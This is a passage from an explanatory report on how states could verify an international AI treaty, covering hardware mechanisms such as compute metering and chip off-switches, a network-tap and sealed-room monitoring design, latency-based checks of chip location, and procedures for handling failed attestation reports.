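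Several weak layers of verification can be strong together. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each independently had a 30 percent chance of revealing a hidden site, the chance that at least one would reveal it would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. Real layers are less independent, because a state that can frighten its staff into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

Ansari's main concern is the time needed to develop the mechanisms a treaty would rely on. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative" and lists six as the core of a multilateral treaty. Four of the six still need research: chips that meter their own compute, cryptographic proof of training, the tamper-resistant FlexHEG design, and off-switches built into chips. The other two, physical inspection and controls on chipmaking equipment, are available now. Ansari does not include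 attesting workloads in a TEE among the six, and considers it a better fit for domestic regulation and voluntary commitments.

The missing mechanisms might take six to eight years or more to develop and spread. Ansari thinks governments can require them only while a few companies dominate chip manufacturing, a period Ansari roughly estimates will end between 2032 and 2036. If those dates are right, there is little time to develop the mechanisms and require their use. Ansari advises governments to fund the research now and not to pass laws that assume it has already succeeded.

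Two people working with MIRI disagree about whether rival states can ever trust the same chip. Gloria Z, who wrote as a fellow there, thinks they might if the designs were open. OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square publish designs for security chips, and manufacturers have put some of these designs into commercial products, including Chromebooks. Rivals already use the same published cryptographic algorithms because anybody can examine them. Companies also have a commercial reason to make private AI services that customers can check, so governments would not have to pay for all the progress. Gloria Z acknowledges that manufacturing is still opaque. A chip's key could come from a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a secret from tiny variations in each chip, so the vendor would never have to insert one.

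Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, recommends that the field put much less effort into general-purpose chips that two rivals could both trust. Cankaya's design uses monitoring devices outside the AI servers:

1. A simple device taps the network cable of a group of servers and computes hashes of everything that passes. Nobody can reprogram it.
2. A glass splitter sends the same hashes to both states. The prover recalculates them to make sure that the device is not sending out anything else.
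3. The prover keeps the underlying data inside its own data centre.
4. The verifier later picks hashes at random. The prover has to load the matching data into a sealed room that contains computers from both sides.
5. Each side's computers repeat the work and check it against the treaty. A result leaves the room only if they agree.

Each side has to trust only its own computers, and both can inspect the glass splitters and similar parts under a microscope. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. It should also take only weeks or months to install.

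Random checks can be effective against a state that wants to keep its cheating secret, because one discovery is enough to expose it. If one workload in 10,000 broke the rules and the verifier checked 50,000 at random, the chance of picking at least one violation would be 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. The computers in the sealed room would still have to recognise that workload as a violation.

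Cankaya describes the design as a working draft and asks readers to find its faults. The design needs guards or cameras at each site, and servers that can communicate only through the tapped cables. The verifier needs access to a building instead of trust in a chip, and a suspicious state may find that access just as hard to grant. Like attestation, the design covers only the sites where somebody has installed the equipment.

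### Checking where a chip is

A verifier who wants to track chips could ask each one to prove where it is. Ansari describes a method from a 2024 study by Brass and Aarne. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so if c is the speed of light and t is the time in seconds, the chip can be no further away than

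distance = c × t ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a chip's answer 5 milliseconds after sending a request. The chip must be within 750 kilometres, which rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. The owner can delay the answer but not speed it up, so a chip can appear further away than it is but never nearer. The method can therefore show that a chip is close to a server, but a slow answer does not show that it is far away.

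A location check needs either a fast signature from the chip or a reliable figure for how long signing takes. An attestation report that took a tenth of a second to produce, as in the guardrail experiment described earlier, would only place the chip within 15,000 kilometres of Singapore, an area that includes China, Europe and Australia.

Brass and Aarne estimated that several dozen servers would be enough, at a total cost of less than $1 million over several years. NVIDIA's H100 already has a TEE that could support the method, and Ansari rates a software version as near-term. The method would fill a gap in US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Ansari notes that the controls do not themselves provide a way to verify who is using a chip after its sale, or to detect whether it was diverted through another country.

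The check locates only the key that signs the answer. Scher and Thiergart identify this as the main security problem. An owner who extracted the key could leave a copy on an ordinary computer in Singapore and send the chip abroad, and the answers would still arrive in 5 milliseconds. They offer physical inspection as an alternative that states could start at once. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left, but the state being inspected would have to let them in.

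Location checks can help detect hidden sites if the verifier also has a register of all chips. Otherwise, the verifier would not notice when a chip does not respond. The register at least shows how many chips are missing and who last owned them.

### When a check fails

A treaty also needs a plan for reports that fail. A mismatched hash might come from a secret training run, an undeclared software update, or a fault in the checking program. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem and mentions cosmic radiation flipping a single bit as another possible cause.

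Even a very reliable system would produce many false alarms at the scale of a treaty. Suppose a data centre with 1,250 servers attests each of them once a day, and one check in 10,000 fails for innocent reasons. The verifier makes about 456,000 checks a year and sees about 46 failures. By chance alone, that number would typically vary by about seven from year to year. If the operator caused ten more failures by cheating, the total of 56 would be only somewhat unusual. The verifier could learn more from the pattern of failures, for example if the same few servers failed every weekend.

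Treating every failure as cheating would soon destroy the agreement, and Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence. Accepting every excuse would let a cheating state blame a malfunction. Cankaya suggests measuring the ordinary failure rate in advance and agreeing on a procedure that reveals more and more information until both sides can determine the cause.

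Baker and colleagues describe steps that such a procedure might include. The verifier could begin by asking for an explanation, which arms control treaties often handle through a standing commission of experts. It could then inspect the suspicious site more intensively, ask for access it would not normally have, and in an extreme case ask the state to switch off some of its computers during the investigation. They also consider partial penalties, so that a state could not get away with a large violation by making it look like a series of small, doubtful ones.

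A missing report is easier to handle, because the treaty can make reporting itself a duty. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear verification, others may presume that a state which refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation. Under a reporting duty, the verifier would not have to prove what a machine was doing when it failed to report. But the rule works only for machines the verifier knows about, and it would put an honest state with unreliable equipment in breach.
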